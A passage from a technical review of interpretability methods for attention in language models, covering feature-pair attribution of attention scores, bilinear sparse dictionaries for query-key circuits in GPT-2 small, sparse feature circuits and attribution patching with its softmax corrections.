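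The pruned graph can be checked without intervening in the model. In a linear graph without constant terms, the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the features where the graph begins, so the sum over those that survive pruning is the part of the activation that the smaller graph explains. Across 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, Ge and colleagues found that hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the output than the ordinary method did with the same number of features. But the check holds the recorded attention fixed, so it cannot detect when a feature whose only role is to direct a head's attention is missing from the graph.

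### Attributing the attention in a second analysis

In the second step, Ge and colleagues look for those features by selecting the heads that carried important edges in the pruned graph and expanding their attention scores into feature pairs. They then trace the features in the strongest pairs back through earlier OV circuits and transcoders. Because those features may have arrived through other heads, whose scores can also be expanded, the procedure may repeat several times.

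Ge and colleagues justify this order in general terms. Attention and many other nonlinear operations have the form $W(x)\,x + b$, where the matrix $W$ depends on the input. One can first treat $W(x)$ as a constant and divide the output among the parts of $x$, then ask how those parts produced $W(x)$. They stress that the first step would be trivial by itself. It is informative only if one also explains how $x$ produced $W(x)$, or shows that $W(x)$ barely varies.

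The second step is a separate analysis with a new target, and it adds no edges to the first graph. Edges in that graph measure contributions to a feature's activation or an output, whereas a feature pair contributes to an attention score. Connecting a pair to the graph would require measuring how much the original target changes when the pair changes, which depends on the scores at every other position.

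On the third prompt in the head worked by hand, the first step would reveal only the weak edge from V, and expanding the score of V's position would reveal only the pair of A and B. To find C, which switches the target off, a researcher would also have to expand the score of position 2. Ge and colleagues argue that passing an explained quantity through a softmax does not undermine the explanation. This seems too optimistic, given the limitation He and colleagues had already acknowledged.

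### Brackets and a repeated word

The simplest circuit that Ge and colleagues describe involves a feature in the output of attention layer 1 that is active inside square brackets. They examined it on sequences such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Its activation comes mainly from a first-layer feature for the opening bracket, which contributed 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3", where the inner pair of brackets has already closed. These shares exceed 100% because other contributions, mostly from a feature for the closing bracket, are negative. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution came through head 1 of attention layer 1.

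That head attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues trace this mainly to a constant bias in the head, which matches the bracket features on the key side. This explanation involves a bias-feature term and no feature pair. The attention is strong just after an opening bracket and fades as the text continues, so a nearby bracket activates the feature more than a distant one.

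The second example traces the induction mechanism through several rounds. The text is "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", where "Web" and "M" are separate tokens. The target feature activates on the second "Web" and raises the score of "M" as the next token.

Along the value path, one feature for "M" at the first "M" supplied 35.0% of the target's activation. Seven other features, which mark either the letter "M" or a single capital letter, supplied another 33.0%. Most of this contribution passed through head 1 in layer 5, an induction head. These shares explain what the head copied, but not why it attended to that "M".

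Ge and colleagues then expanded the head's attention score into pairs of features. The strongest pairs had a "Web" feature on the query side and a feature meaning "the previous token was Web" on the key side. A third round traced the key-side feature to head 2 in layer 2, which attends to the preceding token. Features that collect information from the position embeddings explain that head's relatively high score for the preceding token. The rounds give a readable account of how the model found the earlier "M", but Ge and colleagues had to connect them by interpretation. The account includes no measure of how much of the target's activation depends on the match between the two "Web" features.

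### The same heads with different features

Ge and colleagues also compared two prompts that both lead GPT-2 small to predict "Mary". One is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the other swaps the first two names. Earlier research on this task, called indirect object identification, had treated the two forms alike. Ge and colleagues found that the model uses the same kinds of heads for both. Some heads match the repeated name to its first mention, others pass that information to the last position, and name movers copy the answer.

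The features that determine which name the name movers attend to differ between the two prompts. When Mary comes second, her token has a feature for an entity that follows "and", and the last position has a matching feature that directs attention to such an entity. When Mary comes first, her token instead has a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic, and the last position has a feature that matches that one. Ge and colleagues describe the two circuits as made of completely different features, which overstates the contrast. Their own detailed list has several features with the same role on both prompts, including those for the names and for "and". Still, an analysis of whole heads can miss the differences that do exist, since the same head can attend to the right name for two different reasons.

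Another group of researchers reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's attention outputs. They found features that indicate whether a repeated name's earlier mention came before or after "and". To test this, they changed the names in a prompt, added filler text at the start and put more text between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name from the changed prompt and inserted them into the original run. The model kept about 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where deleting those outputs counts as zero. It kept about 43% when the only change to the prompt was replacing "and" with "alongside".

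The same group expanded the part of a name mover's attention score that comes from layer 5 through one intermediate head. Over 100 prompts, eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variation in this part of the score for the second name, while terms containing an SAE error explained about 15%. Four query-side features indicate whether the repeated name came before or after "and", and two key-side features mark a name that follows "and". Together, these features raise the second name's score when that name is the answer and lower it when it is not.

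Eight pairs is a short list, given that hundreds of layer 5 features were active at the repeated name in these prompts. But each prompt followed one of two templates, and the 62% figure covers only variation in the score among these prompts. The list might be much longer for ordinary text. The researchers also could not build a complete circuit from features, because replacing the attention output of layer 0, 7 or 8 with its SAE reconstruction noticeably weakened the model's performance on the task.

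### The number of possible pairs

A researcher can inspect the strongest pairs on one prompt by hand, but a head could use too many pairs to inspect them all this way. Ge and colleagues gave each SAE and transcoder 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream, before removing weak and very rare ones. Two dictionaries of that size, one for each side of the score, give about 604 million possible pairs per head.

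That count is for one dictionary on each side. A head in layer 5 reads features from eleven dictionaries: one for the embeddings, five for the earlier attention layers and five for the earlier MLP layers. Pairing each query-side dictionary with each key-side dictionary gives 121 combinations and about 73 billion feature pairs. The averages that Ge and colleagues report for each dictionary add up to roughly 565 active features at a position, so one score on one prompt contains about 320,000 nonzero products.

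The prompt thus determines almost entirely which feature pairs are selected, which makes the analysis possible but limits what it can establish. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are specific to certain inputs and might not generalise, which they regard as a trade-off between fine detail and universality. He and colleagues likewise claim no general understanding of Othello-GPT, although they consider attention to the opponent's moves a fairly universal behaviour of that head. A pair that ranks first for "WebM" might be one of thousands that the same induction head uses for other words, and collecting single-prompt analyses does not provide a way to summarise those pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* instead presents a method that learns from data which pairs to keep.

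### Reading pair weights without any data

Liu and Deng, by contrast, used no prompts to find important features, relying instead on the attention patterns they had simulated from pair weights. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, it receives on average more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. The table gives the percentage of features that qualify, averaged over layers, with a looser threshold for comparison.

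| Model | Query specialists (over 95%) | Query specialists (over 50%) | Key hubs (over 25%) | Key hubs (over 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5 | 59.3 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8 | 72.8 | 6.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 21.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

In the Gemma models, a large share of features are specialists that would focus on very few keys in some head, while few features attract strong attention from many queries. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, and a feature needs to qualify in only one of a layer's heads. Specialists are uncommon within any single head. The pair weights still reflect the models' design, since the number of specialists in both Gemma models rises and falls every two layers, matching the models' alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate in this way and doesn't show the pattern.

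Liu and Deng also asked whether the features that matter for attention are easy to name. They classed a feature as semantic if the tokens it promotes or recognises form a coherent group, such as spellings of one word. In most layers of the Gemma models, semantic features had lower pair weights with their best-matching partners than other features did. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens could have higher pair weights. A researcher who studied only semantic features would therefore miss many of the features that could affect attention most in Gemma.

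The method covers only the layer directly after the SAE, so it misses features that matter to heads in later layers. It also normalises each feature separately, although the model normalises the whole residual stream. Liu and Deng found that this difference barely changes the ranking of features in Gemma-2-9B.

They suspect that the low figures for Llama partly reflect its SAE, which has 32,768 features compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. Each simulated query therefore spreads its attention over twice as many keys. A larger dictionary may also split one direction between two features. In their simplified account, if a feature with a pair weight of 6 splits into equal halves, each half has a weight of 3 and may no longer qualify as a specialist. On a real prompt, both halves would be active and the score would be unchanged, but a ranking of pairs would show two weak pairs instead of one strong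 one.

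## A learned dictionary of query-key pairs on GPT-2 small

Two features with a large pair weight may rarely be active together, or only weakly, so a researcher can't tell from the largest weights alone which pairs a head relies on in real text. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) used data to find the pairs that matter. They trained new features for three attention layers of GPT-2 small, computed every pair weight, and removed the pairs that made little difference to the attention pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs remained. They did the work in a mentoring programme, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, and describe the results as preliminary.

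### Two obstacles to an ordinary dictionary

Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons why standard SAEs are poorly suited to attention scores. One is that the score is bilinear. An SAE finds directions in a single vector space, so training one on a head's queries and another on its keys would produce two lists of concepts without showing which keys matter to which queries. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project, used this simpler approach on previous-token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small and a two-layer model. It found interpretable features in every head, and intervening on them had predictable effects. Dot products between the two sets of decoder vectors would give a weight for each query-key pair, but the SAEs don't show which pairs the head uses.

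The other obstacle is attention-irrelevant variance, the variation in keys and queries that disappears in the softmax. Some of it comes from information the layer doesn't use, such as a feature that an early layer writes for a much later one. Unless every head in the layer maps that feature to zero, it changes the keys and queries, and an accurate SAE has to represent it.

### Training on the attention pattern

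Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained their features to reproduce the attention pattern. For each layer they used two encoder-decoders, one for queries and one for keys, with 2,400 features each. Both read the residual stream after layer normalisation. The query network outputs the queries of all twelve heads at once, as a vector of 768 numbers with 64 for each head, and the key network does the same for keys. For head $h$, the rebuilt query and key are

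$$\hat q_i^{\,h} = b_Q^h + \sum_p f^Q_{i,p}\, d_p^{\,h}, \qquad \hat k_j^{\,h} = b_K^h + \sum_q f^K_{j,q}\, c_q^{\,h}$$

where $f^Q$ and $f^K$ are the feature activations, $d_p^h$ and $c_q^h$ are decoder vectors, and $b_Q^h$ and $b_K^h$ are biases. The decoder vectors lie in the head's small space, so the two networks take the place of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

The main loss compares the pattern from the rebuilt queries and keys with the model's own pattern. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two probability distributions are equal. In its usual form, with the model's pattern as the reference, the divergence for one query position is

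$$D(A_i \,\|\, \hat A_i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \log \frac{A_{ij}}{\hat A_{ij}}$$

Suppose a query can attend to three positions with true scores of 2, 0 and −10. If the rebuilt score of the third position is −14, the divergence is about 0.00002. If instead the rebuilt score of the second position is 4, the divergence is about 1.5. Both scores are wrong by 4, so a squared error on the scores would penalise them equally. An error that adds the same amount to all three scores gives a divergence of zero.

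Two auxiliary losses make the same comparison with only one side rebuilt. One combines the rebuilt keys with the model's own queries, and the other combines the rebuilt queries with the model's own keys. Their purpose is partly to keep early training stable and partly to fix the orientation of the head's space, since rotating all its queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. Writing $A[q,k]$ for the pattern that a set of queries and keys produces, the full loss is

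$$D(A \,\|\, A[\hat q,\hat k]) + \alpha\, D(A \,\|\, A[q,\hat k]) + \beta\, D(A \,\|\, A[\hat q,k]) + \lambda \sum \sqrt{f}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the terms. The last sum runs over the activations of both networks. It is an $L_{0.5}$ penalty, which favours a few large activations over many small ones. One activation of 1 costs 1, for example, while four activations of 0.25 cost 2.

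In reply to a comment, Wynroe and Sharkey said that the auxiliary losses did not seem very important. Training without them still converged, but took longer and ended with slightly higher error. This is plausible, because a rotation shared by queries and keys also cancels out of the pair weights.

The same commenter asked how the method compared with separate SAEs that reconstruct queries and keys directly. The authors replied that they had tried this briefly and had needed up to 16,000 features, about as many as in a residual-stream SAE for the same layer, to get comparably good patterns. They took this as further evidence that much of the variation in keys and queries comes from the residual stream and does not affect attention. They also said they had probably not trained those SAEs optimally, so poor training may explain some of the large gap between 2,400 and 16,000 features.

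### Masking the table of pair weights

The pair weight of query feature $p$ and key feature $q$ in head $h$ is now the dot product of their decoder vectors:

$$w_{pq}^{\,h} = d_p^{\,h} \cdot c_q^{\,h}$$

With 2,400 features on each side and twelve heads, the table of pair weights has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 = 69.12 million entries. Wynroe and Sharkey also give a total of about 69 million, but they describe the last factor as the head dimension, which is 64 and would give about 369 million. Their total is correct if the last factor is the number of heads, which they use as the table's third dimension elsewhere.

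Reading off the largest entries in the table of pair weights has two problems. First, the table doesn't include typical activations. A pair with weight 6 adds only 0.06 to a score if both activations are 0.1, while a pair with weight 0.5 adds 6 if the activations are 3 and 4. Second, the table doesn't show whether two features ever occur together, with the key feature at a position that the query can attend to. A model might give large weights to pairs that never do, because packing their features close together saves space and the weights never affect a score.

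*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a quicker filter on GPT-2 small. It describes queries and keys with units from a factorisation of the model's weights, keeps 16 query units and 16 key units per head, and computes the 256 coefficients between them. It then tests only the five pairs with the strongest coefficients in each head on prompts. The test can show that a pair with a strong coefficient has no effect on those prompts, but the filter may exclude a pair with a modest coefficient and large activations before it is tested.

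Wynroe and Sharkey instead learn which entries to keep. They multiply each one by a mask value $m_{pq}^h$, which starts at one, and compute the score from the masked table:

$$\hat s_{ij}^{\,h} = \sum_p \sum_q f^Q_{i,p}\,\big(m_{pq}^{\,h}\, w_{pq}^{\,h}\big)\, f^K_{j,q} \;+\; \sum_q f^K_{j,q}\; b_Q^h \cdot c_q^{\,h}$$

Their formula omits the final sum for simplicity, but they note in a footnote that the calculation needs it. The sum accounts for the query bias, which favours certain key features and so changes the attention pattern, as the SAE's bias did in the earlier expansion. The key bias needs no term because it cancels in the softmax.

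The loss for this stage is the KL divergence between the masked pattern and the true one, plus an $L_{0.5}$ penalty on the mask values. An entry therefore tends to survive only if removing it would increase the divergence by more than it reduces the penalty.

### How many features and pairs remained

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. L0 was between 14 and 20 for each network, so a typical score expands into roughly 200 to 400 products before masking. He and colleagues' unpruned expansion for Othello-GPT had around a million. Masking removed more than 99.9% of the table and left 25,000 to 51,000 entries per layer, or about 2,100 to 4,300 per head. Wynroe and Sharkey note that this is within an order of magnitude of the number of features in an SAE for the same layer.

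Much of the reduction was easy, however, because most features were dead (they never activated after training). Removing an entry that involves a dead feature does not change any score. The table gives the number of live features in each layer and the number of entries that connect two live features, across all twelve heads.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries between live features |
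|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

Between 78% and 94% of the features in each network were dead (Wynroe and Sharkey give 80% to 95%). Excluding these, the mask reduced at most 1.5 million entries to 51,000 or fewer. Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that it removed 80% to 90% of the entries between live features. The counts of live features imply slightly more, at least 89% and possibly as much as 98%, depending on which layer each total belongs to.

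The surviving entries are far from a one-to-one matching between query and key features. If they all connect live features, the average query feature still has at least 90 entries, or about eight key partners in each head. Researchers at Anthropic later trained query and key features in matched pairs.

Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that so many features died partly because attention uses surprisingly few of the features the residual stream can hold. The number of live features stayed fairly stable across runs with different dictionary sizes and learning rates, which supports this explanation. But dead features are also a common training problem, and they had not tried resampling, which resets dead features during training. They had not searched thoroughly for the best training settings either, and they acknowledge that better training might change the result.

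The live features are also active unusually often. With 14 to 20 active at a time, the average live query feature is active on 5% to 14% of tokens, compared with 0.3% for an SAE with 50 of its 16,000 features active. Wynroe and Sharkey initially find this worrying, because features that share a crowded space interfere with one another if they are often active together. The concern eases because none of their networks has more live features than the 768 dimensions of its output. But each head has only 64 dimensions, so the features still have to overlap within a head.

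### How accurate the rebuilt patterns are

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the rebuilt patterns by substituting them for the model's own and measuring the effect on next-token predictions. The substitution preserved almost all of the performance that the model loses when the pattern is set to zero. On visual inspection, the patterns from both the full dictionaries and the masked table seemed highly accurate, with some small discrepancies where attention was more spread out.

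The comparison with a zero pattern is a weak test. Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge that removing attention patterns harms the model relatively little compared with removing other components. If the loss is not very sensitive to the pattern, it can stay low even when the rebuilt pattern has sizeable errors. A pattern of zeros also sets the heads' output to zero, so even a crude substitute might do much better. A more demanding baseline would be each head's average pattern over many texts, which contains no information about the features on a particular prompt. The results support the narrower claim that a small dictionary is enough to keep the model working on typical text.

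### Names, dates and the first token

Wynroe and Sharkey also checked the method on two heads in layer 10 whose behaviour earlier research had explained. Head 0 is a name mover, and head 7 is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. On "John and Mary" prompts, the same feature pair was the most active in both heads. The pair's key feature activates on names, and its query feature activates where a name would fit next, typically after a verb or preposition in a passage about several people.

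It is encouraging that the method found this pair, since nothing in the training singled out names. The pair explains attention to names in general, but not how a name mover favours the correct one of the two names in the prompt. The key feature may be more active on the correct name, or other pairs may account for the preference. Head 7 poses a similar problem, because its queries have to pick out individual predicted tokens. Layer 10 has only 466 live key features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so combinations of features would have to identify most individual tokens.

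The two heads also have opposite effects on the score of the name they attend to. The pair accounts for some of the attention in both heads, but its effect on the prediction depends on each head's OV circuit.

A second query feature connects strongly to the same key feature, but it activates on titles that a name should follow. Wynroe and Sharkey regard this as a different reason for attending to a name, and found that head 0 does not respond equally to all such query features. They suggest that GPT-2 small's seemingly redundant name movers may divide up the contexts in which a name is needed, so that each head can do other work elsewhere. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* offers indirect support. It estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, and shows that some apparently redundant induction heads specialise in long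 repeated phrases and others in short ones. It is still a conjecture that name movers divide their work in a similar way.

In a random sample of layer 10 features, one pair has a query feature for months and a key feature for numbers. A day often follows a month, so an earlier number could be a rough guess at the day. Another pair connects invitations to subscribe or follow with earlier social media text, which often contains clues about the subject, such as whether it is a video or a news story.

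These descriptions come from reading the texts on which each feature is most active. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that this method is prone to error, probably doubly so for relationships between two features, and they could not interpret many of the features and pairs. They report no experiments that test the descriptions by switching off individual pairs.

The pair table was most useful for a frequently active query feature that Wynroe and Sharkey could not interpret, because the texts that activated it most strongly had no obvious theme. One of its strongest partners, which affects several heads, is a key feature that activates only on the special token at the start of a text. The query feature therefore seems to direct attention to that token. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, and attending to the first token is a common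 way to turn a head off. A model would need to do this often, which would explain why the feature is so frequently active. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this default attention may depend on query features as well as fixed biases.

This pair works like A and C in the head worked out by hand, where C switched off the target by drawing attention away from V. Raising the first token's score weakens every value path from other positions.

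### What stays outside the dictionary

The mask reduces the number of pairs, but each remaining entry in the score still multiplies two activations that depend on the input. The dictionary's encoders read the residual stream, so, apart from layer normalisation, earlier features contribute to the input of a query or key feature through fixed dot products, as they do for a transcoder feature. A linear circuit could therefore extend to the dictionary's features, but not through them to the head's output.

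The softmax affects which entries the mask keeps, but it is not part of the dictionary, so the list of important pairs depends on the training text. Suppose a pair lowers one position's score from −10 to −14, and another position always scores 2 in that text. The pair has almost no effect on attention, so the mask will probably remove it. On unusual text where the other position also scores −10, the same pair would reduce the first position's attention from 0.5 to 0.02. Testing on more text like the training text would not reveal this effect.

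The method may also be hard to scale, because the full table has to exist before training can mask it. With 16,000 features on each side and twelve heads, the table would have about 3 billion entries. Wynroe and Sharkey mention this as a possible bottleneck, and they had no results from other models to show how the required dictionary size grows. Lee and colleagues' method avoids training a dictionary or a mask, but researchers using it have to choose in advance which features to look for.

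GPT-2 small adds position information directly to the residual stream, and a commenter also worried that the dictionaries might mix it with meaning. If they did, a pair that looked like a match between two concepts might apply only in certain parts of a text. The commenter proposed measuring how much of each feature's variation position explains. Values near 0% or 100% would mean that the two are well separated.

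### Joining the pairs to the values

The dictionary covers queries and keys but not values, so it contains no edges from one feature to a later one. Wynroe and Sharkey expected the OV circuit to be much easier to decompose because it has no bilinear form or softmax. A commenter suggested training one SAE on the residual stream before the attention layer and another after it. The weight connecting feature $p$ of the first SAE to feature $t$ of the second would be $e_t^{T} W_O W_V d_p$, the same formula as for the value path in the head worked by hand. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* describes a short, similar project that used existing SAEs to compute QK and OV connections in one layer of Gemma-2-2B without running the model. Many of the connections were at least somewhat meaningful, and the OV ones were generally easier to interpret.

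In their reply, Wynroe and Sharkey agreed that the idea was promising but expected the difficult step to be "stitching together" the two halves. They were also unsure how far to treat the QK and OV circuits as independent. The derivative of the head's output gives a reason to doubt their independence. To predict whether a query feature strengthens an edge, a researcher needs to know which value features tend to occur at the same positions as the preferred key features. Neither a table of query-key pairs nor a table of OV weights contains that information.

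Sharkey later worked on a method that accounts for these co-occurrences. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each matrix into parts that each respond to one input direction and write one output direction. Multiplying the parts of $W_Q$ by the parts of $W_K$ expresses the QK circuit as a sum over pairs of parts, much like the expansion into feature pairs. Each part usually contributes to several heads.

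For example, one key part responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words, and matters on 16% of tokens. Together with a query part that is nearly always active, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for value parts active at the same positions and list 17 with strong associations, so a single reason for attending can go with many value paths. They suggest that the copied information helps with tasks such as closing brackets or continuing a list, but confirming this would require tracing how later layers use it.

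The same query part also combines with a key part that is nearly always active to direct attention to recent tokens. The query part matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had previously attended there strongly. Most attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one of these two parts. This may make the bilinear form less of an obstacle than the algebra suggests, since a product with one nearly constant factor is almost linear in the other. But a part can be active on almost every token and still vary in strength, and the more it varies, the further these products are from linear.

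## Gradients through the softmax: sparse feature circuits and attribution patching

Ge and colleagues analysed attention scores separately from the value paths, and Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionary ends at the attention pattern. Neither method measures how much a query-side or key-side feature changes the model's output. One way to estimate that effect is to let the attention pattern vary with the features and differentiate through the whole model, including the softmax. Every kind of influence then becomes an edge in one graph, but each edge's weight reflects only a local slope.

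### Patching and its approximations

The effect to be estimated comes from an experiment called activation patching. Suppose a model reads "The teacher" and, separately, "The teachers". A researcher runs the first prompt again, replaces one activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the other prompt, and records the change in a metric $m$, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is":

$$E_a = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

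Each activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. Attribution patching avoids these runs by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the metric on the original prompt:

$$\hat{E}_a = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. It is accurate if the metric changes along a nearly straight line between $a$ and $a'$. Integrated gradients, a more expensive method, averages the slope at $N$ points between the two values:

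$$\hat{E}_a = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,a' + \frac{n}{N}(a - a')}$$

As $N$ grows, this converges to the true effect of changing that one activation.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied both approximations to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model. They trained one SAE on the embeddings and three in every layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They wrote each of these vectors as the sum of its SAE features and the SAE's error, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but lets them take a derivative with respect to any feature. The errors, which account for 1% to 15% of the variance, are also nodes in the graph.

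To choose the nodes, Marks and colleagues estimated each one's effect by integrated gradients with ten points and kept those above a threshold. For an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$, they multiplied two slopes by the change in the source:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\,(a_s' - a_s)$$

For edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, they subtracted the part that runs through the attention and MLP nodes in between.

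Their main test was subject-verb agreement, in four sentence structures. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to continue with "does" and not "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and computing

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $\emptyset$ the empty circuit and $M$ the full model. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's performance. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance on held-out sentences, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. These figures leave out the first two layers, whose features often respond to specific words and so do not carry over to new sentences.

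The comparison with neurons probably makes SAEs look better than they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work used the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. When they used the activations inside the MLP instead, on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

A circuit small enough to read explained much less of the model's behavior. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and that circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. Its features detect the subject's number and the start of the clause, and promote singular or plural verbs.

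The node estimates were still useful for a task that required finding the right nodes but not accurate edges. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They found a circuit of 67 features and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, the lowest accuracy for any group, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

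A later version of the work also covers Gemma-2-2B, according to a summary by the AI and physics research institute IAIFI. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the thresholds with a learned mask, trained to keep as few features as possible while maintaining task performance. It reports circuits that are smaller and explain more of the model's behaviour than those found with integrated gradients.

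### What an edge through attention contains

Between a residual stream feature and an attention output feature lies a whole attention layer, and the derivative $\partial a_t / \partial a_s$ passes through all of it. Take one head and ignore normalisation and rotary encoding. For a source feature $p$ at position $k$ and an active target at position $i$, the derivative is

$$A_{ik}\, e_t^{T} W_O W_V d_p \;+\; A_{ik}\,(x_i^{T} M d_p)\; e_t^{T}(o_k - h_i) \;+\; \delta_{ik}\sum_j A_{ij}\,(d_p^{T} M x_j)\; e_t^{T}(o_j - h_i)$$

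The first term is the feature's effect through the value path, with the attention pattern held fixed. The second is its effect as part of a key. The third is its effect as part of the query, and it exists only if the source is at the query position. The second and third terms follow from the softmax derivative in the head worked out by hand. An edge in a sparse feature circuit is the sum of all three terms over the layer's heads, so you can't tell from its strength whether the feature supplied the information or directed attention to it.

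In the head worked by hand, feature C switches the target off by drawing attention away from V. With A, B and C active, the slope of the target's input with respect to C is −0.42, so attribution patching predicts that removing C, whose activation is 2, would raise the input by 0.84. This is a little over half the true rise of 1.52, but it improves on a graph with a frozen attention pattern, which would have no edge from C at all.

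Even so, the edge appears only if the slope is taken at the target's input. C has made the target inactive, so a small change in C does not change the target's activation, and a gradient passed back from the model's output through the target would be zero.

All three terms depend on the attention weights, and the query and key terms also depend on features elsewhere in the prompt. The slope for feature A is 0.21 when C is off and −0.21 when C is on. For sentences built from a template, Marks and colleagues average the signed effects over examples, so an even mixture of these two prompts would give A an average effect of zero and hide the edge. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values, which prevents this cancellation but discards the sign.

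### Saturation

The softmax is nearly flat when one position has almost all the attention. Suppose a query can attend to two positions, which score 10 and 0. The higher-scoring position has a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.99995 × 0.000045, or about 0.000045. Multiplying the slope by 10 gives an estimate that setting that score to 0 would lower the weight by about 0.0005. Both positions would then score 0, so the weight would actually fall to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times larger than the estimate.

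Integrated gradients largely avoids this error because some of its points lie where the softmax is steep. With ten points, at scores of 0 through 9, it predicts a fall of 0.62. This is a quarter too high because ten points sample the sharp curve coarsely, but a researcher would still notice the effect.

However, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients only for nodes and computed edge weights from ordinary gradients. A feature that controls a saturated head can therefore pass the threshold for an important node while its edge to the head's output has a weight near zero.

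How often saturation matters depends partly on what you patch. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates for individual nodes with real patching on 30 sentences with relative clauses. The estimates were mostly accurate, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they understated the effects. Kramár and colleagues patched entire queries and keys and found many serious underestimates, often where the patch changed the attention pattern a lot. A single feature usually contributes only a small part of an attention score, so removing it is less likely than patching a whole query or key to move the softmax from a flat region to a steep one.

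### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects this error by treating the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it. For a patched query at position $i$, it combines the query from the second prompt with the original keys, computes the new attention weights $A'_{ij}$, and estimates the effect as

$$\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

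With the correction, the change in the pattern is exactly 0.5 in the example with scores of 10 and 0. In the head worked by hand, with A and B active, removing A lowers the weight on position 1 from 0.88 to 0.50. The target's input changes by 2 for each unit of that weight, so the corrected estimate is −0.76, which is the true effect, while plain attribution patching gives −0.42.

Keys are harder to handle because each one affects the scores of every later query. Recomputing a full softmax for each combination of key and query would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But a patched key changes only one score for each query. If the weight of its position goes from $A$ to $A'$, every other weight is multiplied by $(1 - A')/(1 - A)$. Using this shortcut, Kramár and colleagues correct all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes.

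AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 on the metric and an effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01 and the component looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This requires as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused.

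They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes needed to check each candidate by real patching. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free alternative they tried, and AtP\* did better still. In the largest model, on a prompt about a city and its country, most of the improvement for attention components came from the query-key correction. For averages over many prompts, they recommend using only that correction for attention, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

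This evidence concerns the ranking of components. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the estimated sizes were accurate, since a researcher can measure the top candidates directly. Those sizes matter more in a feature graph, because its edges are supposed to show how much each source contributes. Kramár and colleagues describe how to extend the method to edges but tested it only on nodes.

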